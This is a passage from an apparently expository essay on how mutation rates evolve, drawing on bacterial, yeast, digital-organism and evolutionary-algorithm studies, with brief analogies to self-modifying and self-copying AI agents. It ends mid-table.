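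Of these populations, Ara+6 comes closest to testing whether ever stronger mutators win. One lineage had a damaged *mutS* gene, which raised its rates of both point mutations and small insertions and deletions. A rival lineage had a *mutT* defect, which raised only its rate of point mutations. The *mutS* lineage remained a minority and was extinct by generation 20,000.

These histories are evidence against the idea that a mutation rate, once it starts to rise, will keep rising until the population fails. All twelve populations survived for more than 73,000 generations, and the mutation rate later fell in four of the six mutator populations. A load of about 1 per cent also implies a harmful mutation rate far below the fatal level of 0.69. Some further increase did occur in Ara−3, which already had a *mutS* defect. It acquired a *mutY* defect at about generation 48,250, and the class of mutation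 that *mutY* normally prevents became more common.

*Evolutionary Instability Of Genomic Mutation Rate In Rapidly Adapting Asexual Mutator Escherichia Coli Populations* shows that how mutation rates evolve depends strongly on selection. All the bacteria started with a mutation rate a hundred times the normal one. Two populations had to survive three antibiotics in turn, and in both, every survivor sampled at the end had an even higher rate. The same one-letter insertion in *mutT* had spread in each. Another 30 populations grew for 900 generations on limited glucose, where adapting faster brought a smaller benefit. Of the clones sampled from them, 9 per cent had a higher rate than the ancestor, 68 per cent the same rate and 23 per cent a lower one. A new mutator apparently took over in only one of the 30 populations, and an antimutator in one other.

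The number of antimutators is surprising because theory predicts that they should be rare and slow to spread. The thesis attributes them to direct benefits unrelated to the mutation rate. *Normal Mutation Rate Variants Arise in a Mutator (Mut S) Escherichia coli Population* similarly reports that, within 1,300 generations, a strain with a deleted repair gene produced variants whose mutation rate was more than 35 times lower. The deletion could not simply have reversed, and the load alone should not have favoured such variants so soon, so the researchers also considered the lower rate incidental. If they are right, theories that count only the load underestimate how often a raised mutation rate falls.

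Extremely high mutation rates can fall very quickly. *The mutational landscape of Bacillus subtilis conditional hypermutators shows how proofreading skews DNA polymerase error rates* (2025) followed bacteria through 21 rounds of a mutation accumulation experiment, in which repeated bottlenecks of very few cells keep selection weak. The most error-prone strain made 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ errors per DNA letter per generation, which is more than two errors per cell division in a genome of about 4.2 million letters. The rate fell in all four lines of this strain, by up to about fiftyfold, and in one line it fell as early as the second round. In a strain with a tenth of that error rate, only one line showed a significant fall, of about 2.5-fold. The mutator state in these strains is conditional, so random damage to whatever switches it on may have lowered their rates more easily than is possible in natural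 mutators.

A runaway increase in mutation rate may still destroy some populations. Singh, Hyun and Sniegowski (2017), in *Evolution of mutation rates in hypermutable populations of Escherichia coli*, kept lines of mutators at very small population sizes. Lines that died out tended to have evolved higher mutation rates, and survivors lower ones. Extinction therefore tends to remove the highest rates from a collection of such lines, even if selection within each line does little to stop rates from rising.

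### Recombination and load in yeast

The yeast mutator that Raynes and colleagues tested spread only in asexual diploids, which have two copies of each gene. The mutator cells lacked the repair gene *MSH2* and made up about half the cells at the start. After 150 generations, they had nearly taken over seven of the ten asexual diploid populations. Their overall advantage there was about 2.3 per cent per generation, compared with an estimated disadvantage of 7 per cent in the sexual populations.

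The mutator also declined by about 3.1 per cent per generation in asexual haploids, which have one copy of each gene, and recombination cannot explain that decline. Two of the three haploid mutator clones tested at the end had become fitter than the original ordinary strain, so some mutators did adapt, but not enough to keep up with the ordinary cells around them.

Before the experiment began, haploid mutators were already 2.4 per cent less fit than ordinary haploids, while diploid mutators were about as fit as ordinary diploids. Raynes and colleagues think severely harmful mutations caused this difference. Most such mutations are recessive, so in a diploid a second, working copy of the gene hides them, but in a haploid they kill or cripple the cell at once. The sexual yeast also became haploid each time it formed spores, so it was exposed to this extra harm as well as to recombination, and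 the experiment cannot separate their effects.

Raynes and colleagues could not rule out that losing *MSH2* harms haploid cells directly, regardless of any new mutations. Galeota-Sprung later made that explanation much less likely. He found that yeast without this repair system had more than 2 per cent lower fitness. He then counted lethal mutations by watching thousands of individual cells bud, and separately measured how many surviving cells grew poorly. Together, the deaths and poor growth accounted for the whole reduction in fitness, so harmful new mutations appear to explain it.

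His finding that DNA exchange hinders mutators in *E. coli* is cleaner evidence about recombination than the yeast experiment. Unlike sexual yeast, bacteria do not alternate between one and two copies of their genes, so exchanging DNA does not expose them to a new kind of harm.

### When improvements run out

A mutator's advantage should fade once its carriers have adapted. *Costs and benefits of high mutation rates* (Giraud et al., 2001) reports this in mice colonized by *E. coli*. According to the summary in *Benefits of mutation* (Weitzman, 2001), bacteria with a defective *mutS* gene had an advantage in the first two weeks but lost it once they had adapted to the gut. They had also accumulated mutations that were harmless there but often harmful in other environments, and they competed less well when the researchers moved them to new mice. A high mutation rate can therefore do harm that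 appears only when conditions change.

*Hypermutation-induced in vivo oxidative stress resistance enhances Vibrio cholerae host adaptation* describes a more direct test. The researchers gave mice equal numbers of ordinary cholera bacteria and mutators with about 100 times the mutation rate. Both did about equally well at first, but by the sixth day the mutators had a more than 1,000-fold advantage. In mice that also received an antioxidant, which relieves a chemical stress in the gut, the mutators gained no advantage at any point. The bacteria and their mutation rates were the same in both groups of mice, but the antioxidant relieved the stress that a beneficial mutation could have helped the bacteria withstand.

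Lethal stress favours mutators especially strongly, because a mutation that lets a cell survive helps it more than any ordinary improvement in growth. In *Adaptive tuning of mutation rates allows fast response to lethal stress in Escherichia coli*, researchers mixed mutators with ordinary bacteria in 5 per cent ethanol. Mutators took over within one growth cycle from every starting ratio tested, with no sign of the cut-off that Chao and Cox found. A strain with *mutS* deleted was also fitter in ethanol than one with a milder *mutS* defect that raised the mutation rate about tenfold. When the ethanol concentration stayed constant, the mutation rate soon fell.

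Tuffaha and Wahl (2025), in *The role of environmental stress in promoting mutators through evolutionary rescue*, worked out when this should happen in a population that will die out unless it adapts. Assuming complete linkage, they found that strong mutators improve the chance of survival most when the ordinary mutation rate is low, because ordinary cells are then unlikely to produce the necessary mutation in time.

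### How much load a mutator can carry

*Low mutational load and high mutation rate variation in gut commensal bacteria* (Ramiro, Durão and colleagues, 2020) reports *E. coli* in the mouse gut with mutation rates up to 1,000 times the normal level. These lineages coexisted with ordinary ones for more than 1,000 generations, and the number of mutations per lineage ranged from 4 to more than 600. The researchers estimate that a typical harmful mutation reduced fitness by no more than 0.01 per cent, so even 600 harmful mutations would together reduce it by less than 6 per cent. A further mutation in the DNA-copying enzyme also stabilized the fitness of these extreme mutators. A thousandfold rate can therefore persist for a long time if each mutation does very little harm, although a sixtyfold rate immediately reduced fitness in haploid yeast.

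A mutator can succeed within a population without making the population adapt better. Sprouffske, Aguilar-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018), in *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli*, evolved strains with four different mutation rates, the highest about 100 times the normal one. After 3,000 generations, they measured growth in the original environment and in more than 90 new ones, and concluded that high mutation rates limit adaptation.

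### The kind of mutation matters too

A damaged repair gene raises the rate of some mutations much more than others. *Mutational Spectrum Drives the Rise of Mutator Bacteria* (Couce, Guelfo and Blázquez, 2013) compared *E. coli* mutators with a defect in either *mutT* or *mutY*. Each defect increases a different type of single-letter change. For each of three antibiotics, the study measured the growth rate of 42 resistant colonies from each strain. On rifampicin, the *mutY* mutators produced fitter resistant cells than the *mutT* mutators did, and on streptomycin the order was reversed. The strains did not differ on tetracycline, which served as a control because all the available resistance mutations were about equally good.

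Sequencing explained the reversal. The type of mutation that *mutY* defects favour produces some of the fastest-growing rifampicin-resistant cells, but mostly a slow-growing kind of streptomycin-resistant cell. A mutator may therefore succeed against one drug and do badly against another, even though its mutation rate is the same.

Couce and colleagues used simulations to estimate how much the size of beneficial mutations matters for hitchhiking. Their mutators were 100 times as likely as ordinary cells to produce a beneficial mutation. When that mutation was equally good in both, a mutator took over in 0.6 per cent of 35,000 runs. In another 9.3 per cent, improved mutators and improved ordinary cells both became established, and the ordinary cells always won because they had a lower load of harmful mutations. When the mutators' beneficial mutations gave 80 per cent more benefit, the mutators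 took over in 12.2 per cent of runs. They could then win even against improved ordinary cells, because the bigger benefit outweighed their load. This agrees with Ferrare and Good's calculation that the size of beneficial mutations can matter more than their number.

### What hitchhiking requires

These experiments point to three conditions for a mutator to spread by hitchhiking:

1. Tight linkage: the mutator has to stay with the beneficial mutation it caused until that mutation has spread.
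2. Large available gains: the population must be able to improve a good deal, through mutations of a kind that the mutator produces.
3. Tolerable load: the harmful mutations must cost less than the beneficial one brings, at least until the sweep is over.

Each condition can fail while the other two hold. Exchanging DNA made it harder for mutators to spread in *E. coli*, the antioxidant took away the cholera mutators' advantage, and haploid yeast mutators declined without any recombination.

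Whether a given mutation rate is safe or fatal depends on the setting, because the second and third conditions depend on each other. The improved cells in Chao and Cox's chemostats had an advantage of about 16 per cent, so they could have carried a load that would stop a mutator with less to gain. The balance also shifts as a population adapts. In Ara−1, the linkage was as tight as ever when the *mutY* lineages took over, and their lighter load gave them an advantage of only half a per cent.

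## The case that selection lowers a mutation rate

Ara−1 was running short of large improvements when its mutation rate fell. According to the reduction principle in population genetics, when none are left and mutation and selection have reached a balance, a variant that lowers the mutation rate spreads, and so does any later variant that lowers it further.

Altenberg (2009), in *An Evolutionary Reduction Principle for Mutation Rates at Multiple Loci*, traces the first case of the reduction principle to Marcus Feldman's 1972 work on a gene that controls recombination. Uri Liberman and Feldman gave a general version for mutation rates in 1986. In 2017, Altenberg, Liberman and Feldman extended the proof to genes with any number of variants and any strength of linkage to the gene that sets their mutation rate.

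### A population with nothing left to gain

*Evolution under Stochastic Transmission* (Heinrich-Mora and Feldman, 2025) uses a simple model in which one gene has a working version and a damaged one. The damaged version lowers its carriers' fitness by a fraction s. Each generation, mutation damages a fraction u₁ of the working copies, and damaged copies never recover. Selection removes damage as fast as mutation adds it once the damaged version makes up u₁/s of the population. Average fitness is then 1 − u₁. If s is 0.2 and u₁ is 0.05, a quarter of the population carries the damage.

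Now suppose that a variant lowers the rate to u₂ in its carriers and always stays linked to the gene. Carriers with a working copy have a fitness of 1 and lose only a fraction u₂ of their offspring to damage. Compared with the population as a whole, they multiply in each generation by

(1 − u₂) / (1 − u₁)

which is above 1 whenever u₂ is below u₁. The severity of the damage does not appear in the formula, just as it did not affect the total load in Lynch's result.

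The hundredfold mutators in the earlier example had about 0.02 harmful mutations per genome per generation. In a population of such mutators, an undamaged cell that regained the ordinary rate of 0.0002 would multiply about 2 per cent faster than average. If it survived its first few generations, its descendants would grow from one cell in ten million to half the population in about 800 generations. Recombination slows this spread because it separates the gene for the lower rate from the undamaged genes it has preserved, but in the model it never makes the lower rate a disadvantage.

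The proofs assume an infinite population that mates at random in an unchanging environment and is already near its balance. They also assume that the variant affects only the mutation rate. Rapid adaptation violates the assumption that the population is near balance. At balance in an infinite population, every version of a gene that mutation can produce already exists at a steady frequency, so mutation can't produce a new one. But when a population has just entered a new environment, most of the genomes that would do well there have never existed, and a mutator may be the first to produce one.

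Good and Desai's theory connects hitchhiking with the reduction principle. As improvements become rarer, the wait τ for the next one grows, and the stable mutation rate of 1/τ falls towards zero. A single population can therefore start with hitchhiking and end up where the reduction principle applies.

Some exceptions remain even at balance. The usual proofs assume that a variant scales the chance of every mutation by the same factor. Altenberg let the rates differ between genes and found that a variant can spread while raising the rate in some genes, as long as it lowers the rate enough in others. Selection does not lower the rate in genes that make no difference to fitness. Altenberg also describes a "principle of partial control", which says that if a variant controls only some of the processes that alter the genes under selection, selection may raise the rate of the processes it controls.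 A self-modifying agent might be in this position if it edits only its own prompts and tools while its developers keep replacing the underlying language model.

Another exception arises when the mutation rate varies from one generation to the next. Suppose a lineage makes no errors in nine generations out of ten and damages 45 per cent of its working copies in the tenth, an average rate of 4.5 per cent. After ten generations, 55 per cent of its copies are undamaged, compared with 60 per cent for a rival with a steady rate of 5 per cent, so the rival does better despite its higher average rate. Heinrich-Mora and Feldman show that under complete linkage the logarithm of the undamaged share, averaged over generations, determines the outcome, so rare bursts of change do more harm than the average rate suggests. Recombination can reduce this harm by separating the variant from the genes it has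 just damaged. In one of their examples, a very erratic variant with a mean rate of 4 per cent shrinks by about 16 per cent a generation under complete linkage, but grows by 0.02 per cent a generation when genes reshuffle freely.

### Why organisms do not reach zero

If selection kept lowering the mutation rate, mutation should eventually stop. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* (de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues, 2026) credits the geneticist Alfred Sturtevant with first asking why it does not. Sturtevant suggested that organisms may be unable to prevent every mutation. Some physical minimum must exist, but most cells seem to be well above it. In men, the cells that lead to sperm accumulate single-letter mutations about ten times more slowly than neurons do, although both have the same genome.

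One reason selection may stop lowering a mutation rate is that accurate copying itself reduces fitness. It takes energy and a share of the genome for repair genes, as *Population size interacts with reproductive longevity to shape the germline mutation rate* explains. Suppose that each halving of the harmful mutation rate doubles this loss of fitness. The total loss, from harmful mutations and accurate copying together, is then smallest where the two losses are equal, and selection opposes any further reduction in the rate. A change that lowers the mutation rate can also have a harmful side effect. *Antimutator and Mutational Spectrum Effects Can Combine to Reduce Evolutionary Potential* describes *E. coli* that mutate less because they lack the gene *nudJ*, but cultures of this strain reach a lower maximum density.

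The other explanation is random drift, the change in a variant's frequency caused by luck in who reproduces. Drift outweighs selection when a variant changes fitness by much less than 1/(2N), where N is the effective population size. This is the size of an idealized population with the same amount of drift. Michael Lynch argued that drift sets a lower limit on mutation rates, called the drift barrier. Each further reduction in the mutation rate removes less load than the one before, until the benefit is too small for selection to act on.

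The estimate based on Saeidi and colleagues' model shows roughly where the barrier lies. A mutator that adds ten mutations a generation lowers fitness by about 0.08 per cent, so one that adds a single mutation lowers it by 0.008 per cent, and one that adds a tenth of a mutation by 0.0008 per cent. With an effective population size of 10,000, the threshold for selection to act is 0.005 per cent. Selection can barely act against the mutator that adds one mutation, and the weaker one can spread by chance. With an effective size of a million, the threshold is 0.00005 per cent, and selection acts against both. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* cites an estimate by Lynch that counts only one generation of new mutations against a mutator in a sexual species. That would halve these fitness losses but hardly move the barrier.

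Asexual populations have a drift barrier too. James and Jain note that as the rate of harmful mutations falls, the next antimutator's chance of taking over shrinks until it equals that of a neutral variant. In the simple model above, a cell that halves the ordinary bacterial rate of 0.0002 gains an advantage of only 0.01 per cent. Even without bad luck, its descendants would need about 160,000 generations to grow from one cell in ten million to half the population.

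Comparisons between distant species fit the drift barrier. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* reports that mutation rates vary about a thousandfold across the tree of life, and that species with larger effective populations tend to have lower rates. It also describes experiments in which bacteria whose mismatch repair system had been deleted quickly evolved lower mutation rates. The bacteria could not restore the deleted genes, so they must have improved their remaining repair systems, which selection had left less accurate than they could be.

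The evidence within animals is weaker. de Manuel and colleagues report that mutation rates per DNA letter per generation vary roughly tenfold across animals, while generation times vary a thousandfold. They doubt that drift alone would produce such similar rates. Long-lived species tend to have small effective populations, which weakens selection. But a variant that adds mutations every year does more harm in a species that waits longer to reproduce, so the two effects may partly cancel.

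Neither limit keeps a program's mutation rate above zero. Leaving a file unchanged saves the computing time that an edit would have used, so resource use favors fidelity instead of limiting it. Drift can slow the decline in a small population of agents, but a single inherited instruction to stop editing could reduce the frequency of edits to zero in one step. Some self-copying language models have already switched mutation off.

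### Digital organisms that lowered their rates too far

Selection can favor a lower mutation rate even when it is harmful in the long run. Clune, Misevic and colleagues showed this in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (2008), using digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete.

Each population began with 3,600 identical programs of 100 instructions. Every new program replaced a randomly chosen one, so programs that copied themselves faster left more descendants. A program doubled its running speed whenever it evolved the ability to perform one of 77 logic functions, such as checking which digits two numbers have in common. No population ever collected all of these rewards.

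The researchers first tested 15 fixed mutation rates, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per genome per generation, with 50 populations at each rate for about 15,000 generations. Final fitness was highest at about 4.64 mutations per genome, where fewer than 1 in 100 offspring are exact copies of their parent. That rate includes harmless mutations, and the populations could not shrink, so it is not comparable with the 0.69 harmful mutations that would eventually be fatal to dividing cells.

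They then let the rate evolve. Each program carried its own mutation rate, which had an even chance of changing at every replication, usually by no more than about 7 per cent. Some populations started with a rate of 10 and others with 0.001. Both groups ended with rates far below 4.64 and were much less fit as a result. The table gives fitness relative to the ancestor as a base-10 logarithm and as the equivalent number of doublings.

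| Mutation rate | Final log fitness | Equivalent doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 4.64 | 14.45 | 48 |
| Evolving, starting at 10 | 4.61 | 15 |
| Evolving, starting at 0.001 | 1.23 | 4 |

In the populations that started with a mutation rate of 10, the rate fell to the best rate and then below it. In those that started at 0.001, the rate rose for a time, as it does in newly adapting bacteria, but stayed at less than a hundredth of the best rate.

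Fitness early in the fixed-rate runs suggests why selection lowers the mutation rate. Before generation 50, the populations with the lowest rate were the fittest. A rate of about 2.2 was best between generations 50 and 230, and 4.64 was best only after that. A lineage that would have been best after 15,000 generations first had to survive a few hundred generations against rivals that lost less fitness to harmful mutations.

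Clune and colleagues tested this with contests between two types of program that differed only in their fixed mutation rates. One type had the best long-run rate and the other did not mutate. The type without mutation drove its rival extinct within 40 generations in all 50 runs, although it could never improve again. If the two started in equal numbers, it must have multiplied at least 20 per cent faster on average. A single new logic function would have doubled the rival's speed, more than closing that gap, but evidently none arose in time. Types with mutation rates of 1.0 and 2.15 also beat the type with the best long-run rate in every run, within 800 generations.

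The result held up when the researchers changed the ancestor, the number of rewards, the stability of the environment, and how often and how far the mutation rate could change. It also held up when they made increases in the rate up to about 1.6 times as likely as decreases. This last check is relevant to Sniegowski and Gerrish's argument for a runaway increase, although their own simulations had a much stronger upward bias. Clune and colleagues also doubt such an increase because they think the argument assumes a smooth landscape, on which some small improvement is always within reach.

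### Why wide valleys push the rate down

To test whether a rugged landscape was responsible, the team built simpler worlds. Each genome had ten positions, each holding an A or a B, and fitness depended only on the number of Bs. The environment switched every 300 generations between rewarding Bs and penalizing them, so the population always had something to adapt to. The researchers could create a fitness valley by giving genomes with intermediate numbers of Bs the lowest possible fitness. A lineage could then reach the better peak only through several simultaneous mutations or through very unfit ancestors.

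With no valley or a narrow one, the mutation rate evolved to nearly the best value whether it started at 1 or at 0.00001 mutations per genome. Average fitness was slightly higher than at the best fixed rate, probably because the populations' mutation rates could change over time. As the valley widened, the best rate rose but the evolved rate fell, until it was orders of magnitude too low.

Harmful mutations lower a lineage's growth in every generation, whereas a high mutation rate helps only when some descendant crosses a fitness valley. If crossing takes k particular mutations in the same copying, its chance is roughly proportional to the mutation rate raised to the power k. Halving the rate immediately halves the loss of growth, but it also makes the wait for a crossing about twice as long if one mutation is enough and eight times as long if three are needed.

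That longer wait gives the next antimutator more time to spread. In a population of 3,600, a variant that avoids 0.1 harmful mutations per generation needs about 80 generations to grow from a single copy to half the population. If an improvement usually arrives every 20 generations, a mutator often spreads with one before the antimutator can take over. If it takes 500, the antimutator easily spreads first, and the next improvement then takes even longer to arrive.

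In another set of contests, Clune and colleagues used a valley three steps wide, where the best mutation rate was 0.24. They matched programs with this rate against equal numbers with a lower one. In half of the contests, all the programs started on the lower peak. In the other half, one program with the best rate started across the valley, which removed the wait for a program to cross. Each pairing ran 250 times for up to 300 generations, and some runs ended without a winner.

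| Rival's mutation rate | All start on the lower peak: wins for 0.24 / wins for rival | One program with rate 0.24 starts across: wins for 0.24 / wins for rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 238 / 2 | 249 / 0 |
| 0.06 | 149 / 24 | 242 / 0 |
| 0.12 | 185 / 12 | 229 / 1 |

Removing the wait almost eliminated the rivals' wins, which is strong evidence that the wait lets low rates invade. Rivals seldom won even when everyone had to wait, but the longer experiments, in which the rate evolved to such low values, lasted 50 seasons, each with another wait. A rival with a 10 per cent chance per season would be almost certain to win at least once in 50 seasons. A new variant's real chance per season is smaller because it starts as a single program rather than half the population, but new variants also keep appearing.

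### Search algorithms that carry their own mutation rates

Programmers of evolutionary algorithms ran into the same problem when they tried to let selection set the mutation rate. They had good reason to try, because the best rate varies during a search. Belavkin, Channon and colleagues (2012), in *Monotonicity of Fitness Landscapes and Mutation Rate Control*, explain this with sequences of letters and a target sequence. Take 100 letters from an alphabet of four. If 90 of them are wrong, changing every letter at random leaves only about 70 wrong, so a drastic change is almost sure to help. If one is wrong, only 1 of the 300 possible single-letter changes helps, and any larger change leaves the sequence no better. Across 115 fitness landscapes measured from how strongly certain proteins bind to DNA, the best rate rose as fitness fell, and rose more steeply in more rugged landscapes.

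*Effective Mutation Rate Adaptation through Group Elite Selection* (Kumar, Miikkulainen and Liu, 2022) describes why self-adaptation, in which each candidate solution inherits its own mutation rate, tends to fail. Most mutations make a good candidate worse, so the candidates that keep their scores are mostly those that hardly mutate. Their low rates spread, the average rate shrinks towards zero, and the search stalls at a mediocre solution that a moderate fixed rate would have improved. Imposing a minimum rate does not solve this, because a minimum high enough for early exploration may be too high for fine adjustment later.

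Their remedy separates the rates from the candidates. The algorithm keeps a small population of rates and applies each one to a whole group of candidates. It judges a rate by the largest improvement in its group and copies the best rates, with slight changes, into the next generation. Suppose a high rate makes 99 candidates worse by one point each and one candidate better by five. Its average effect is a loss of 0.94 points, so a rate of zero does better on average. But the high rate wins by five points if each rate is judged by the best result in its group. A rate that is far too high still loses, because even its best candidate gets worse.

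Kumar and colleagues compared the methods on six standard mathematical test problems with up to 1,000 variables, and on image-recognition and control tasks. Ordinary self-adaptation did well only on relatively smooth problems. On rugged ones its rates became too small, while group selection came close to the rates found by a procedure that used much more computation to run the search 100 generations ahead. The improvement depends on a change to the selection criterion, which the programmers had to build in. A rate's survival no longer depends on how the average candidate using it performs, as it must when each candidate inherits its own rate.

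Dang and Lehre (2016), in *Self-adaptation of Mutation Rates in Non-elitist Populations*, proved that ordinary self-adaptation can succeed under the right conditions. Their algorithm evolves strings of zeros and ones that score one point for each 1 before the first 0. It is non-elitist, meaning that it does not automatically keep its best strings. Each string carries either a low or a high mutation rate, and each child has a small chance p of switching to the other rate.

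They first showed when a fixed mutation rate is too high. Suppose selection gives the best string at most α children on average, and each child receives χ mutations on average. The chance that a child has no mutations is about e^(−χ), so the best string leaves at most about α × e^(−χ) intact copies on average. If that number is below one, the algorithm keeps losing its progress, and the time it needs grows exponentially with the length of the string. When each parent is the better of two random strings, α is at most 2, so the limit on χ is about 0.69. The same calculation gives the fatal rate of harmful mutations for cells that divide in two.

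Self-adaptation avoids this failure if the low rate is safe, the population is large enough, and switching is rare. The population can be small because the required size grows only with the logarithm of the string's length. Switching must be rare because every switch from the low rate to the high one puts a good string at risk. If strings with the low rate leave 10 per cent more intact copies than they need to maintain their numbers, the condition in the proof limits the switching probability p to about 8 per cent. In Clune and colleagues' valley experiments, by contrast, a 10,000-fold difference in how often the mutation rate changed did not affect where the rate ended up. Those rates changed in small steps, so a single change seldom did serious harm.

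Dang and Lehre also ran the algorithm 1,000 times on strings of 200 digits, with average rates of 0.4 and 2 mutations per string. Most of the population adopted the high rate early on, but began to switch back to the low rate at about 60 leading ones, and almost all used it from 108 onwards. At the high rate, 90 per cent of children keep ten leading ones intact, but only 25 per cent keep 138 intact. Each selected parent had four children on average, so at 138 leading ones an average of only one child would keep its parent's progress. The best rate fell as the strings gained more leading ones that a mutation could ruin, and the evolved rate fell too.

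In their most surprising proof, the string of all zeros has a high score and the whole population starts there, so a lineage has to get much worse before it can do better. An algorithm that always keeps the best strings has to cross this wide valley of low scores in a single jump, which takes an impractically long time. With a fixed low mutation rate, the population stays stuck on the starting peak, while a fixed high rate lets it leave but keeps it from finishing. Choosing between the two rates at random for every child also fails. Self-adaptation with a 5 per cent chance of switching rates succeeds in a time that grows roughly with the square of the string's length.

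This result differs from the one with digital organisms because the valleys have different shapes. In Dang and Lehre's problem, strings that leave the peak gain a point for every further leading 1, and selection is mild enough for some of them to survive while they climb. In Clune and colleagues' experiment, every genome in the valley had the minimum fitness, so a lineage that entered it gained nothing by moving towards the other side.

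## The case that selection moves change to where it pays

A genome's mutation rate is an average over its genes, and selection can raise the rate in some genes and lower it in others while the average hardly changes. Altenberg's version of the reduction principle allows for this. On this view, the overall rate is the wrong quantity to predict, because a lineage does best if mutations are frequent in the few parts where change often helps and rare elsewhere.

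Raising the mutation rate in one gene can carry a much smaller load than raising it across the whole genome. The ancestor of Lenski's populations had about 0.0005 point mutations per genome per generation, so with roughly 4,000 genes, a given gene mutates about once in eight million cell divisions. Suppose a population needs to change only one gene. A hundredfold mutator changes it 100 times as often and carries a load of about 2 per cent, as in the earlier example. A variant that raises the rate 10,000-fold in that gene alone changes it 10,000 times as often, but adds only about 0.001 mutations per generation, so its load is at most about 0.1 per cent. Linkage is also tighter when the sequence that causes the mutations lies inside the gene it changes, because recombination hardly ever separates the two.

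Biologists call this localised hypermutation, and many bacteria that live in or on animals have it. De Ste Croix, Holmes and colleagues (2020), in *Selective and non‐selective bottlenecks*, define it as a mutation or recombination rate well above the rest of the genome's, usually more than 1 in 100,000 per division at a single site. The highest rates reach about 1 in 1,000, according to *Genomic and Global Approaches to Unravelling How Hypermutable Sequences Influence Bacterial Pathogenesis*. Most of the hypermutable genes affect molecules on the cell's surface, which the host's immune system attacks, while genes for basic metabolism and DNA copying mutate slowly. Many of the mutable sites are short repeated sequences that easily gain and lose copies. According to *Mutation bias and adaptation in bacteria*, repeats help because a mutation that switches a gene off may stop being useful later,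 and a repeat makes it easy for another mutation to switch the gene back on.

Similarly, in Hintze's experiments with self-copying language models, a replicator adapted when it varied only its controller, while blindly mutating everything tended to break the copying program.

### A mutable site that evolved in the laboratory

The repeats that make some sites in wild bacteria mutable can arise by accident, so these sites don't prove that selection favoured them for their mutability. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (2025), Barnett, Meister and Rainey report watching a mutable site evolve in *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. This bacterium takes two forms in an unshaken tube of broth. One overproduces cellulose and builds a mat at the surface. The other makes no cellulose and thrives once a mat exists, but it uses up the oxygen below the surface, which again favours mat-builders.

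Each tube started from a single colony of one form. After six days for mat-builders, or three for the other form, the researchers spread a sample on a plate and looked for colonies of the opposite form. If they found any, one of those colonies started the next tube, so every switch required a new mutation. If they found none, they declared the lineage extinct and replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage. They ran four groups of eight lineages each.

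The researchers identified 548 mutations in 84 genes in one group of lineages that went through 80 rounds of switching. The early switches involved many different genes, but a single regulatory gene eventually accounted for 306 of the 520 switches. In 186 of those, the gene gained or lost copies of a seven-letter sequence near its start. Once this kind of switch became common, the share of lineages that died out at each round fell from 26 to 10 per cent. In cells with six copies of the sequence, the gene mutated in this way more than 10,000 times as often as in the ancestor, although the mutation rate elsewhere in the genome had not risen.

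Two of the other groups became general mutators instead. They lost the use of DNA repair genes, and their genome-wide mutation rates rose 300-fold and 350-fold. The fourth group died out at its 48th switch. Four groups under the same selection are too few to estimate how likely each outcome is, but the experiment is as much evidence for hitchhiking mutators as for localised change.

### How the gene became easy to switch

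The regulatory gene encodes an enzyme that breaks down the chemical signal for making cellulose, so the cell builds a mat only when a mutation disables the enzyme.

The gene contains the letters GGTGCCCGGTG, in which GGTG occurs twice. As a cell copies its DNA, the two strands sometimes separate and rejoin one repeat out of place, which adds an extra GGTGCCC. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so seven extra letters shift every triplet that follows and disable the enzyme. The gene is repaired if it loses the extra copy or gains two more, since 21 extra letters make seven whole triplets. Every added copy gives the strands another place to slip, so the gene switches on and off more often as the repeat grows.

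Many other mutations could disable the enzyme, but some, such as the loss of a large piece of the gene, are almost impossible to reverse. Cells that had gained the extra copy were about five times as likely to survive the next switch as cells that had switched in any other way.

The first duplication became likely only because of earlier mutations. By the time the successful lineages began to spread, the gene and the DNA just ahead of it had acquired 24 mutations, each of which had switched the cells from one form to the other. Some weakened the enzyme, and later ones compensated by making the cell transcribe the gene more often, until transcription reached 30 times the ancestral level. Heavy transcription makes DNA more prone to mutation. The rate of slips in the gene had already tripled before the first duplication, which raised it another 150-fold.

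Each of the 24 mutations spread because it produced the form that the cells needed at the time. The gene's growing mutability was a side effect, which became useful because the same two challenges kept returning. A common objection to selection for evolvability, that selection cannot prepare a lineage for conditions it has not yet met, therefore does not apply to this case.

### Why whole lineages had to compete

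Inside a tube, selection favours whichever cells grow fastest. A cell with a reversible defect in the gene builds a mat just as well as one with an irreversible defect, so neither has a growth advantage. But the lineage with the irreversible defect is more likely to fail at the next switch.

Replacing failed lineages created selection for reliability. When a lineage died, a copy of a more reliable one took its tube and acquired its own mutations, so later improvements could build on earlier ones. Without replacement, all four groups would have died out early, because at a failure rate of 26 per cent a lineage has only about a 5 per cent chance of surviving ten switches in a row. A self-improvement loop that scores each new version only on its present tasks would likewise not reward an edit for being reversible, unless it also tracked how the version's descendants performed.

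In a second experiment with harsher selection, Barnett and colleagues started 32 lineages from cells with one extra copy of the sequence, cut the population size 30-fold, and allowed only a day for each switch. Most lineages made the first switch by losing the extra copy, and all of those failed the next day, while the lineages that had switched by gaining copies survived. After ten switches, the survivors had eight extra copies on average, and some had 16. Selection had quickly raised the mutation rate at this one site to suit a faster cycle.

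The mutable site also helped lineages improve in other ways. Of the switches away from mat-building, 21 per cent of those that used the repeat brought a further mutation, compared with 6 per cent of the others. In one lineage, two such mutations together raised the fitness of the mat-building form by about 40 per cent. The site probably helped because cells that switch early have more time to spread other improvements before the next transfer.

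Barnett and colleagues call their selection regime contrived and expect such strict conditions to be uncommon in nature. But infection may come close, because often only a few cells survive the passage to a new host or an attack by the immune system. De Ste Croix and colleagues argue that these bottlenecks drove the evolution of mutable sites in bacteria.

### Digital organisms in alternating environments

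A lineage can become more evolvable by mutating more often or by producing a better mix of mutations. Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, tested both in digital organisms. Populations of up to 22,500 programs, each 100 instructions long, evolved for about 30,000 generations. The environment switched about every 3, 30 or 300 generations between two states, each of which rewarded three logic functions that the other penalised. For comparison, some populations lived in a constant environment, and others faced random changes in the set of rewarded functions about every 30 generations.

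The first experiments fixed the mutation rate at about one mutation per ten offspring. The researchers took the most common program at the end of each run, made every version one or two mutations away (more than three million), and counted those perfectly suited to the opposite state.

| Environment | Median number of mutants suited to the opposite state |
|---|---|
| Constant | 1 |
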